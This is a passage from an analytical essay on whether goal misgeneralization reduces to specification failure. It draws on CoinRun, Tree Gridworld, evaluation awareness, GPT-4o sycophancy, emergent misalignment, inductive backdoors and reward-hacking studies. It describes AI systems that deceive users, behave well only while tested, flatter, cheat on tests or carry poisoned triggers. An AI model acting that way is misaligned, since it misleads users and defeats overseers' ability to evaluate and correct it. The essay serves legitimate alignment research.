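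They also tried training for longer. When the cheese was off the dish in 0.1% of levels, agents trained in the ordinary way still went for the dish after 200 million steps, but gradually stopped as training continued. When the share of such levels was lower, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough to stop agents from going for the dish.

The same failure therefore has several cures:

| Change | Reward and level generator | Result in the dish game |
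|---|---|---|
| None, with the cheese off the dish in 0.1% of levels | | Agent pursues the dish |
| Take the cheese off the dish in 1% of levels | Generator changed | Agent pursues the cheese |
| Train well beyond 200 million steps | Same | Agent gradually comes to pursue the cheese |
| Choose levels by regret | Same | Agent pursues the cheese with most versions of the method |
| Mark the dish in one grid instead of six | Same | Agent pursues the cheese fairly reliably |

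An engineer who tried only the 1% remedy would probably conclude that the levels caused the failure, and one who tried only the single grid would blame the input format. Both fixes work, and either engineer would be wrong to dismiss the other's, because the failure depended on having both few disambiguating levels and a learner biased towards the dish.

One could object that the input format belongs to the training situations rather than the learner, and in some sense it does, because the agent receives different numbers. But the mazes, the rewards and the information in the input are the same, and it would be odd to say that the designers specified a different goal by copying a grid. The objection doesn't apply to Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, where the random seed alone could change which object an agent preferred.

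CoinRun provides some evidence on the other side. Shah and colleagues reproduced the original failure with a different training algorithm and a different network, which had a memory that the first network lacked. These are only two learners, but changing the learner clearly does not always prevent the failure.

A better reply for the defender is that two of the fixes in the table, longer training and regret-based selection, work only because some levels placed the cheese away from the dish. Both amplify the evidence from those levels. If the cheese is on the dish in every level that training can reach, there is nothing to amplify, and only a suitable bias or luck would lead the learner to the cheese. The choice of levels therefore has a special role, but it doesn't fully determine what the agent learns.

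### How far small games can be trusted

Researchers built most of these games to produce goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues say that many of their own examples therefore provide little information about how likely it is in practice. They would like estimates of how often a feature that never varies in training causes this failure when it varies later. Langosco and colleagues expect the conditions for goal misgeneralization to be common, because almost every real task needs varied training, and complex environments contain many proxies. This is reasonable, but their experiments did not measure how common those conditions are.

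The thresholds also differ between games. Moving 2% of the coins made a large difference in CoinRun, while the corner game needed about 10% under ordinary training. Even within the dish game, the threshold changed with the length of training and the number of grids. An engineer working on a different system could conclude that rare disambiguating cases may not be enough, but could not use these results to choose a percentage.

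The remedy is also unusually easy to apply in these games. The reward is a few lines of code that stay correct wherever the coin or the cheese is placed, and a program can generate as many new levels as needed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume both conditions and note that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

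## Situations that training cannot include in advance

Langosco and colleagues point out that in many real applications, it is infeasible to collect training data that match the conditions in which a model will be used. If nobody could have supplied the missing cases, it is less clear how it helps to say that the designers specified the training distribution badly.

Sometimes goal misgeneralization can fairly be called a specification failure. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights by watching a user choose. It models her score for each flight as a weighted sum of the flight's cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant is trained on two choices, and both times she takes the only non-stop flight on offer. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain these choices just as well, and an assistant that learns them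 will book expensive night flights. The user could easily have ruled those weights out with one more example, in which she chose a cheap daytime non-stop flight over an expensive one at night.

People miss such cases even in fairly simple tasks. Shah and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and a pneumonia classifier that partly relied on which hospital an X-ray came from. More varied photographs and more hospitals might have helped, but the remedy is less clear when the feature that later changes had been the same everywhere.

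### The restaurant scheduler

Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a user's social life. The user usually met friends in restaurants, so the system could have learned to arrange meetings either where she prefers or in restaurants. Then the pandemic starts and she asks for a video call. A system that learned to arrange meetings in restaurants reminds her how much she has been missing the curry at her usual place. When she says she would rather not get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID.

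The researchers call the absence of a pandemic a "fixed" feature, meaning one that never changed during training. Their other examples include the absence of a major world war and quantum computers not having replaced ordinary ones. Nobody could list all such features, let alone vary them. The researchers also worry that in a world with many powerful AI systems, a change in one feature could make a few systems fail, which would change conditions for the others and cause more failures.

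A defender of the reduction claim can reply, with good reason, that the designers did not have to foresee a pandemic, because the two goals also lead to different actions when the user has a cold or a friend has moved abroad. A few such cases in the training data would have distinguished the two goals. CoinRun agents that trained with coins near the end of the level learned to collect coins anywhere, so what an agent learns from ordinary cases can carry over to stranger ones.

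Even with the additional data, the system could learn to book restaurants unless someone is ill or abroad, a rule that fits the data but fails in a pandemic. The designers would also have to suspect that the system was learning the restaurant goal before they thought to add such data. Pointing out that they never showed it a friend who lives abroad is useful because it names a case to add, but the criticism that they left out whatever turned out to matter applies to every training set.

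### Chopping down the last tree

An agent can also bring about the new situation itself by getting better at its task. In Tree Gridworld, Shah and colleagues placed an agent on a 10-by-10 grid with ten trees and gave it 1 point for each tree it chopped down. When $n$ trees are left, and $n$ is below ten, a new one appears with probability

$$r=\max\!\left(10^{-6},\;0.3\times\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+10)}\right)$$

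The chance that a new tree grows is about 29% with nine trees left and about 9% with one, but only one in a million with none. The best strategy is therefore to chop less when trees are scarce. The agent learns continually, with no separate test phase, and nobody resets the grid. At any moment, its training data are everything it has experienced so far.

At first the agent moves at random and seldom chops anything, so there are usually ten trees. As it becomes more skilled, its reward rises and the forest thins. But it keeps chopping when only one to three trees are left, and in most of the 256 copies of the grid run in parallel, it chops down every tree. It then gets almost no reward for a long time. Eventually the agent learns to leave the last trees alone, and the forest and the reward recover. By the end it hardly chops when there are six trees or fewer, chops often when there are seven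 or more, and usually keeps between six and nine standing.

Until its reward first peaked, the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. "Chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" were therefore both consistent with its experience. It had no experience of chopping skilfully in a thinning forest, and could not get any until it became skilled.

It seems wrong to blame this on a badly specified distribution. The designers specified the whole environment, including the rule for new trees, and destroying the forest does not maximize long-run reward there, so the optimizer is at fault by Wentworth's formal test. If "training distribution" instead means the agent's experience so far, that experience did leave the goal open, but it came from the agent's own moves rather than a list of levels. The designers could have started some grids with two or three trees, but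 an unskilled agent might still seldom have chopped the last one.

Continued learning corrected the mistake only because the trees could grow back. When the researchers set the minimum probability of regrowth to zero, the agent still drove the trees extinct and never recovered. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post by the same team, makes the general point that whenever a system acts, its past is the training situation and the present is the test. A system with the wrong goal might also do something that stops its training, and then the goal would not be corrected.

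### A digit that marks training

A comment on *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* describes the purest version of the problem, in which every training input has a 0 added and every deployment input has a 1. Designers who notice the digit can delete it. But if the digit stands for whether the model is in training, nobody can add an input with a 1 to the training data, because any input they train on gets a 0.

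What the digit does to a model depends on the learner. An ordinary neural network multiplies each input $x$ by a weight $w$, and training changes the weight by an amount proportional to the input:

$$\Delta w\;\propto\;-\,x\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

Here $L$ is the training loss and $h$ is the sum that the weighted input feeds into. If $x$ is always 0, the weight keeps its random starting value (unless the training method also shrinks unused weights). In deployment the digit becomes 1, which adds a random constant to the network's calculations. This might make no difference or make the model clumsy, but there is no particular reason to expect it to give the model a new goal that it pursues competently. For a simple network like this, Wentworth seems right that a system has no reason to use the digit unless it has worked out that it is in training.

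Shah and colleagues compare two highly capable models. The intended model does its task as the designers wanted. The deceptive model has some other goal, but it knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly, so it behaves exactly as the intended model does throughout training. Even a correct scoring function would score the two the same, so the scores cannot determine which one training will produce.

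Moving the coin in CoinRun exposes an agent that merely runs right, but a new training level does not expose a deceptive model that recognizes the level as training. This limits the practical use of reducing goal misgeneralization to specification failure. The training distribution certainly does not distinguish the deceptive model from the intended one, but the obvious remedy, adding cases, may do nothing. Real inputs, however, carry no digit marking them as training or deployment. The model has to infer from the content whether anyone is checking its behaviour, and designers have some influence over how easy that is.

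### Training on the important decisions

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay from January 2026, proposes training models directly on the decisions people worry about most. Its author, who spent about two decades in a lab that trained neural networks, thinks that sorting test cases into "like training" and "unlike training" is too crude. Suppose a network learns to recognize forks from examples with three and five tines. A four-tined fork is new but falls between the examples. A six-tined fork falls outside them in one respect, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table does so in several. Hoping that a model trained to behave well as a chatbot will also behave well when running the world is like hoping that the network will recognize the wooden fork.

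The essay suggests generating many scenarios around a few key decisions. In one, a user argues persuasively that the model should leave its developer's control. In another, the model encounters a strong argument that its real goal is not the one it was given. Designers would also vary details that should make no difference, such as length and setting. These scenarios could be a small share of all training. The essay describes the method as a way to choose training data for both inner and outer alignment, so an engineer could use it without first deciding which had failed.

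The author is cautious about how much it would help. If most of a model's training rewards one thing but a few scenarios teach it to say its goal is something else, a strong reasoner might conclude that the scenarios were wrong.

A reader objected that Anthropic appeared to have tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become better at recognizing tests. The author had not realized this and called it bad news. The author suggested that the training might have contained too few complex ethical situations, and that these might have been so alike that the model could easily classify them as tests. More variety might help, but the author was unsure how much.

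Anthropic's report on testing the model, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, describes experiments on this "evaluation awareness". According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, researchers found internal features that became active when the model read emails designed to lure it into blackmail, and that seemed to represent the situation as artificial. When they suppressed these features, the model talked much less about being tested and in some cases misbehaved more often, though it was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that the model's internal recognition of tests "grew more salient during training" and influenced some of its behaviour even when the model did not mention it.

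This supports part of the reader's objection. Recognition did grow during training, but that alone does not show that the alignment scenarios caused the growth. The suppression experiment is more informative about the digit. It keeps the scenario the same and weakens the model's sense that the scenario is a test, which is roughly what changing the 0 to a 1 would do. Some of the good behaviour in tests depended on that sense, though by no means all of it. (Suppressing internal features can have side effects, so the comparison is not exact.)

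Later evidence suggests that the problem affects more than one model. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. It does not consider such reasoning harmful in itself, but recommends studying it throughout training because it may stop appearing in the model's written reasoning. The speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* expects it by default in modern models trained with reinforcement learning. The speaker also questions how far anyone can trust the other 80% of a model's runs if it mentions being tested in 20% of them. Attempts to reduce a model's awareness of being tested may only make that awareness less visible.

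So an engineer who adds the important decisions to training may not be able to find out whether this worked. In CoinRun, researchers could move the coin and watch, because the agent could not recognize that it was being tested. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, makes a related criticism of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, arguing that the assessment would probably have been less reliable if the model had been misaligned at the end of training. A reassuring test result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since tests may be less reliable when a model is misaligned, which is when people most need them.

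### A defect with nobody to blame

The reduction claim can still be true as a description, because a specification can be defective even if nobody could have done better. Wentworth counted birth control as a failure of the objective, although natural selection has no designer to blame. By that standard, the scheduler's specification was defective before 2020, even though its designers had been reasonable.

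The description can even be useful if the designers keep a list of conditions that never varied in training. When one of those conditions changes, the operators know to recheck the system before relying on it. But this works only for conditions that someone thought to list. For the rest, Ngo's objection that the category is too broad is a fair complaint about how little guidance the description gives, but it doesn't show that the description is false.

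Wentworth's other answer was that learning methods can be robust to the shifts people care about, even without examples of them. One objection is that no method can be robust to everything. Suppose $k$ situations never occur in training, and that the right answer in each is either yes or no. There are $2^k$ possible sets of right answers. Each guess is right in exactly half of them, so any method averages

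$$\frac{k}{2}$$

correct guesses across all the possibilities, however clever it is. This is a simple form of what theorists call a no-free-lunch theorem.

The theorem does not refute Wentworth's answer, because it gives equal weight to worlds in which the unseen cases are unrelated to the seen ones. He asked only for robustness to some shifts. But a method can beat the average only if it relies on an assumption about how new cases resemble old ones, and the training data alone cannot justify that assumption. If the scheduler handles the pandemic well, that is partly because of the learner's biases.

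Shah and colleagues reply to the no-free-lunch objection differently. They expect the worst failures to come from models that trick people, and such a model must in some sense know that people do not want what it is doing, or it would have no reason to trick them. So designers do not need to foresee every situation. They can look for ways to use the model's knowledge, for instance by examining its internal computation.

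This reply covers the scheduler as well as the deceptive model. In the story, the scheduler misleads the user, and it may do so knowing that she prefers a video call, even though its training included no pandemic. By contrast, nothing suggests that the Tree Gridworld agent knew the forest would not grow back, so there was no hidden knowledge for anyone to find. Its first serious mistake was also permanent wherever the trees could not return.

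## Telling wrong feedback, missing cases and learner bias apart

Sometimes nobody could have foreseen the situation in which a model goes wrong. Before engineers settle on that explanation, they should rule out simpler ones, since the designers may have rewarded the unwanted behaviour by mistake or left out cases they could easily have added. Three questions help:

1. Did training reward the unwanted behaviour in cases that actually occurred? If so, some of the feedback was wrong.
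2. If not, were cases that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy missing or rare? If so, the feedback was silent or nearly silent.
3. If there were plenty of such cases, why did the learner still prefer the proxy? The answer must lie in the network, the training method or the random seed.

All three questions are about what happened in training, so answering them doesn't require guessing what reward the designers would have given outside it. The two CoinRun agents trained with $R_A$ and $R_B$ had identical training histories, so the answers are the same for both.

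### Records and retraining

To look for wrong feedback, engineers need a log of the training cases with the model's outputs and rewards, and a more reliable way to rescore a sample of them. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) gives two ways to do this for models that may have exploited a loophole. Researchers can replace a hint that gives away the answer with a wrong hint, or replace a flawed answer-checking program with one that doesn't have the flaw. A response that passed only because of the loophole then fails.

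Training logs may not contain enough information to tell these causes apart. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tried to trace a language model's behaviour to the responses that had taught it. The logs held only a code for each response, not its text, so Nautiyal had to generate new responses from a saved copy of the model.

Researchers need a guess about the proxy goal to look for missing cases, because without one they can't count the cases in which the proxy and intended goals call for different behaviour. They can also use the guess to choose which cases to add in a retraining test like the one with the moved coins.

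To test for learner bias, engineers retrain the model with a different seed, network or length of training. One new run is not enough, because results can vary widely between seeds. Nautiyal trained a small language model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Three runs with the same settings but different seeds produced models that gave this response on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

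### How far the rewards would have to change

With a similar aim, Richard Ngo proposed in *Outer vs inner misalignment* to classify misbehaviour by its cause. He calls a failure outer if incorrect training rewards were the main cause, and inner if the learner's inductive biases were. Because rewards and biases both affect everything a model does, he suggests measuring how much the designers would have had to change the rewards to prevent the misbehaviour.

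He gives no formula, but one can write the idea down. Let $r$ be the list of rewards that a model received and $\hat\pi(r')$ the policy it would have learned from a different list $r'$. The smallest sufficient change is then

$$\Delta=\min_{r'}\big\{\,\lVert r'-r\rVert\;:\;\hat\pi(r')\text{ behaves well in deployment}\,\big\}$$

where $\lVert r'-r\rVert$ could simply be the number of rewards that differ. If correcting a few rewards would have been enough, $\Delta$ is small and the failure is clearly outer. If a strong bias would have survived almost any change, $\Delta$ is large and the failure is inner.

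Ngo's measure works badly for CoinRun. In the original levels, touching the coin and reaching the right-hand end always happen together, so no choice of rewards on those steps favours one over the other. CoinRun therefore counts as an inner failure, even though moving 2% of the coins helped a great deal. The measure covers changes to the rewards but not to the cases, so it puts missing cases in the same category as learner bias. An engineer could avoid this by counting added cases as changes too.

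$\Delta$ also depends on what designers can reward. Ngo notes that if they could reward a model's internal activity as well as its actions, more failures would count as outer. He likes this feature of the definition because turning an inner failure into a more visible outer one is a step towards fixing it.

Rohin Shah thinks that asking for the primary cause helps with intuitive judgments but is hard to make precise, because a failure often has no single root cause. For example, more disambiguating levels, longer training or a less prominent dish could each have largely prevented the mouse from going for the dish instead of the cheese. This objection is less of a problem for Ngo's measurement than for his two labels, because an engineer can report, without naming a root cause, how many rewards, how many new cases or what change to the learner would have prevented a failure.

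### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Nobody can retrain a large model with every possible change to its rewards, so Ngo suggests using methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Researchers call this training data attribution. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, start from a standard estimate, the influence function:

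$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m}=-\nabla_\theta\phi(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta^*,z_m)$$

Here $\phi$ measures the behaviour, $w_m$ is the weight of example $z_m$ in training, $\theta^*$ denotes the trained model's parameters and $\ell$ is the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The last factor gives the direction the example pushes the parameters. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the total loss, and its inverse corrects for how sharply the loss would rise if the parameters moved. The first factor converts the parameters' movement into a change in behaviour. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, so researchers have to check its estimates by removing examples and retraining.

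Nautiyal tested such methods on reinforcement learning, using the "frobnitz" behaviour because its cause was known. During part of training, some responses containing "QZXBT" had received a bonus. In an earlier, closely matched set-up, removing the responses that got the bonus and retraining had reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of random responses had changed nothing.

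The attribution methods scored at least four times better than chance, but a control that ranked training steps only by how much they changed the model, ignoring the behaviour, did about as well. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned anything at all, not the responses that taught it the trigger. When Nautiyal compared individual responses, the results varied between seeds, and even between two batches of responses from the same model. One signal, at the level of the trigger word, held on every seed.

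These results come from one small model and one artificial behaviour, but they suggest that engineers cannot yet measure $\Delta$ reliably in this way after reinforcement learning. Someone could also try several methods and report only the one that supports their claim about the data, as *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns.

### InstructGPT and GPT-4o

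Wrong feedback is hard to rule out as the cause of InstructGPT's shoplifting advice, since the labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have disagreed about such answers. To settle this, we would need the scores for harmful answers and for polite refusals of the same requests. If the harmful answers scored higher on average, training rewarded the unwanted behaviour. If the refusals scored higher, the feedback was right but there may have been too little of it. If labellers never saw a refusal, the two cannot be compared. Shah and colleagues expect such records to become harder to analyse as systems become more complicated.

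OpenAI has published much more about GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

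Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of two signals. The primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If user ratings have weight $u$ and the primary signal has weight $1-u$, the flattering answer's advantage is

$$2u-(1-u)=3u-1$$

At $u=0.2$ this is −0.4 and training favours honesty. At $u=0.4$ it is +0.2 and training favours flattery, although neither signal has changed.

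If OpenAI's account is right, the feedback was wrong, and this was an ordinary misspecification. But OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not publish the scores of individual training answers. Its review before launch also shows why rescoring needs an independent judge. A small trial with users went well, but OpenAI measures such trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. None of its launch checks tested for sycophancy, and it launched the model even though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

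The size of $\Delta$ for GPT-4o depends on what counts as a change. Lowering one weight might have prevented the failure, but correcting the ratings one at a time could have taken far more work. Nautiyal cites a finding that sycophancy can be so widespread in preference data that filtering it out means discarding much of the data.

### Bad advice and broad misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a small data set of 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

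Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect with incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also found that four smaller models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time after training on bad advice and less than 0.5% of the time after training on good advice.

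The training data were therefore wrong, but only about cars. Training rewarded bad advice on that subject, and the data contained nothing about robbing banks. A model could have learned to give bad advice about cars and stayed harmless on other subjects, so something else must explain why the bad behaviour spread.

Owain Evans, whose team discovered the effect, suggested an explanation in an interview on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* (Qureshi, 2026). A language model learns about many kinds of character from its pretraining text. A character who is malicious about Python code but kind and honest about everything else would be very strange. A generally malicious character is more familiar and fits the insecure code just as well. Evans does not claim this is a full explanation, since networks can also learn very narrow habits.

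There is good evidence that the model's earlier training matters. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant structure before any fine-tuning. But the form of the data matters too. Vetter and colleagues searched for web documents that activated such features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably produce misalignment, but it did when a language model had rewritten the same material as questions and answers.

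Paulo and colleagues asked which examples of bad career advice led a model to give misaligned answers. They trained a model on 5,900 examples, and it gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, with 12 runs for each comparison.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All the bad advice | About 45% |
| Without a random fifth | Barely changed |
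| Without the most influential fifth | About 40% |
| Without the least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

So influence scores pick out examples that matter more. They worked best on the model that had produced them, so an example's influence depends partly on the learner. But training on a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, led to slightly more misalignment than training on all of it, so removing even most of the examples would not have prevented the failure. By Ngo's measure this counts against calling it an outer failure, yet every example was bad advice, and good advice would have avoided the problem. A large $\Delta$ may therefore reflect a lot of wrong feedback rather than a strong learner bias.

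Wang and colleagues needed much less data to reverse the effect. They took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Evans warns that such repairs can be less complete than they look. His team trained a model on mostly normal recipes, but poisoned the ones that contained seafood. The model seemed well behaved until someone mentioned the sea. It suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. An engineer who retrains a model to test a diagnosis also has to test the model in contexts that resemble the original bad data.

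### Ninety harmless facts

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Evans's team also tested whether a model could become misaligned without any bad examples. They fine-tuned a model on about 90 answers to harmless personal questions, such as its favourite soup or composer. Each answer fits many people, but together they fit Adolf Hitler. The data never named him, and the team deliberately excluded politics. After training, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and talked about expanding Germany's territory.

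Someone who inspected these examples one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. They were not silent in the way CoinRun's levels were, however. To see the difference, treat the learner as weighing two explanations of its data $D$, that it is playing Hitler or that it is playing some other character. By Bayes' rule, if the answers $d_i$ are independent given the character, the odds after training are

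$$\frac{P(\text{Hitler}\mid D)}{P(\text{other}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{Hitler})}{P(\text{other})}\prod_{i=1}^{90}\frac{P(d_i\mid\text{Hitler})}{P(d_i\mid\text{other})}$$

Suppose each answer is twice as likely from Hitler as from the alternative. A filter that looks at one example at a time can hardly detect a factor of 2, but 90 such answers multiply the odds by $2^{90}$, or about $10^{27}$. In CoinRun, by contrast, a successful run is equally likely whether the goal is the coin or the right-hand end, so every factor is 1 and the odds stay the same however many levels are added.

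Networks do not literally carry out this calculation, and a network could memorize the 90 answers without drawing any conclusion from them. But the calculation shows how data can mislead in combination even when each answer is correct. Engineers looking for wrong feedback therefore have to examine the data as a set and consider what the model already knows, because the facts point to Hitler only for a learner that has read about him. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) supports this with evidence from prompting. It reports that putting between 4 and 32 biographical facts in a model's prompt, without fine-tuning on them, could make the model abandon its identity as an assistant.

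A defender of the reduction claim can fairly count this as a failure of the training distribution, since the designers chose the examples and could have added some in which the model gives its name as an AI assistant. Judging by the seafood recipes, such examples might confine the persona to certain topics without removing it.

### Correct answers with suspect reasoning

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o-mini can learn to cheat when every answer it trains on is honest. The researchers gave the model coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by making a special exception for that case. They also told the model to pass the tests even if that meant cheating in this way, and it cheated 28% of the time. They then kept 146 honest solutions, deleted that instruction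 from the prompts and trained the model on the result.

The model cheated more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When the researchers trained it on honest solutions with the instruction left in, it cheated less.

The 146 examples included the reasoning before each solution, and the model learned to imitate that reasoning too. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one test was wrong. In one example, the model considered working around the incorrect tests and then decided to write the correct program first.

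As with the pull requests, the feedback was correct if only the solutions matter, but some of it was bad if the reasons matter too. Unlike CoinRun's designers, these researchers could have applied the stricter standard, because the model wrote out its reasoning and they could have filtered that as well.

The effect also depended on the learner. The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. In every model, though, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than leaving it in.

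*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes its training data as not underspecified, because the training and test problems came from the same distribution. A commenter replied that filtering out the dishonest solutions itself creates a shift between training and testing. This is true of the responses, though not of the problems. Other commenters wanted to see the model trained on the solutions without the reasoning, and the lead experimenter agreed that this would be valuable. Until someone tries it, the reasoning is a plausible but unproven cause of the cheating. The researchers add that this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

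### The argument that real feedback is always contaminated

Goal misgeneralization, by definition, follows correct feedback. Some people argue that feedback is almost never correct outside toy settings. Real training environments contain wrong labels, software bugs and opportunities that the designers never considered. Human raters may reward agreeableness more than sincerity. A model that truly had the intended goal would sometimes tell raters what they did not want to hear, and would therefore score a little below the best achievable score:

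$$V^R(\pi_{\text{intended}};\Lambda^{\text{Train}})<V^*$$

In CoinRun, the intended policy and the proxy earn the same reward during training, so a learner might find either. On this argument, the intended policy earns less reward than the proxy, so training steers the learner away from it.

The argument is also that small errors in a model's goals will not correct themselves the way small errors in its skills often do. A model with a faulty rule for logarithms can discover the fault when a calculation goes wrong, but a model that has come to value making people dependent on it gets no such correction from the world.

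If this is right, most real failures involve misspecification in the ordinary sense, so they would be specification failures even if the training distribution weren't counted as part of the specification.

Some of the feedback in real training data is wrong. *X-Coder* (2026), which describes training on synthetic programming problems, reports that 5.27% of the labels on individual tests were wrong. Even perfect human judgments may not be enough. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* points out that they can be too expensive to use throughout training, so developers train a second model to predict them, and that model can be wrong about unfamiliar behaviour.

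But wrong rewards do not always favour wrong behaviour. Write the reward for response $i$ as $R_i+e_i$, where $R_i$ is correct and $e_i$ is an error. Many methods for training language models compare several responses to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the average:

$$(R_i+e_i)-(\bar R+\bar e)=(R_i-\bar R)+(e_i-\bar e)$$

If the error is the same for every response, the last term is zero and the error does no harm. *X-Coder* makes this point about its own data, since all eight responses to a problem are run on the same tests. The errors cancel only partly, and errors that depend on the response do not cancel at all. A rater's preference for flattering responses is one such error, so the argument is stronger where people judge answers than where a program checks them.

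The amount of contamination matters too. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect data, misalignment appeared in their tests once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. But the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% incorrect data, and they note that deliberate poisoning can work with much smaller fractions.

Finding errors in the feedback does not show that they caused a particular failure. An engineer who finds that 5% of the labels are wrong still has to check whether any of those labels rewarded the behaviour in question, and whether that behaviour disappears after retraining on corrected labels. If it persists, missing cases or the learner's biases may explain it.

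## Choosing what to change

Correcting a reward in situations a model never trains on leaves the model unchanged, as Rohin Shah accepts. A remedy therefore has to change something that affects the result of training. Engineers can correct the feedback, add cases or give some more weight, change how the learner generalizes, or keep several possible goals and choose between them. If "specification failure" is a useful diagnosis, it should help them decide which of these to try.

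### Correcting the feedback

Shah and colleagues recommend making sure the scoring function is good before trying to prevent goal misgeneralization. Some people think a good scoring function would be nearly enough. They point out that someone who eats ice cream gets a pleasant signal and becomes more likely to eat it again, so learning has reinforced exactly the behavior that was rewarded. They conclude that the way to avoid this kind of failure in AI is to avoid rewarding bad actions.

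One reply is that this advice amounts to telling designers to use the true reward function, which they don't have. Developers often train on a learned reward model, and nobody knows exactly what it rewards. The advice also covers only bad actions that occur in training. The CoinRun agent never ran past a coin during training, so the designers had no bad action to stop rewarding.

The same thing can happen with language models. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Gemma-2b-it on questions about greatest common divisors. In some examples users asked for the answer, and in others they proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked the model to confirm it. The model got better at maths, but it also began confirming wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly when asked directly. It did this more on maths questions than on questions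 about capital cities and medicine. All the training examples were correct, so there was no incorrect feedback to fix.

When the feedback is wrong, the obvious remedy is to correct it, but *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can be expensive or infeasible.

### Adding cases

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested how widely a few added cases can affect a model's behavior. They generated conversations designed to require one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, in one of twelve domains, such as health or law. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a user asks whether a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier is real, and the criteria call for a clear retraction.

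The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared it with a model that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separately built evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

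In a stricter test, the added conversations were all about health. The resulting model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding problems, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

To separate the effect of the cases from that of the feedback, the researchers ran a control experiment that kept the 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the beneficial traits. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the original rewards had significantly improved seven. So the new cases needed the right rewards to produce these improvements, just as a corrected reward needs cases to apply to. This fits the objective reading, which treats the reward and the training distribution as a single quantity.

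The health experiment fits it less well. A model could be honest about medicine and still cheat at coding without losing any reward on the added conversations. The researchers attribute the result to a few shared tendencies in the model that many kinds of good behaviour depend on. If so, the added conversations worked because of how the model generalizes, not because they ruled out cheating.

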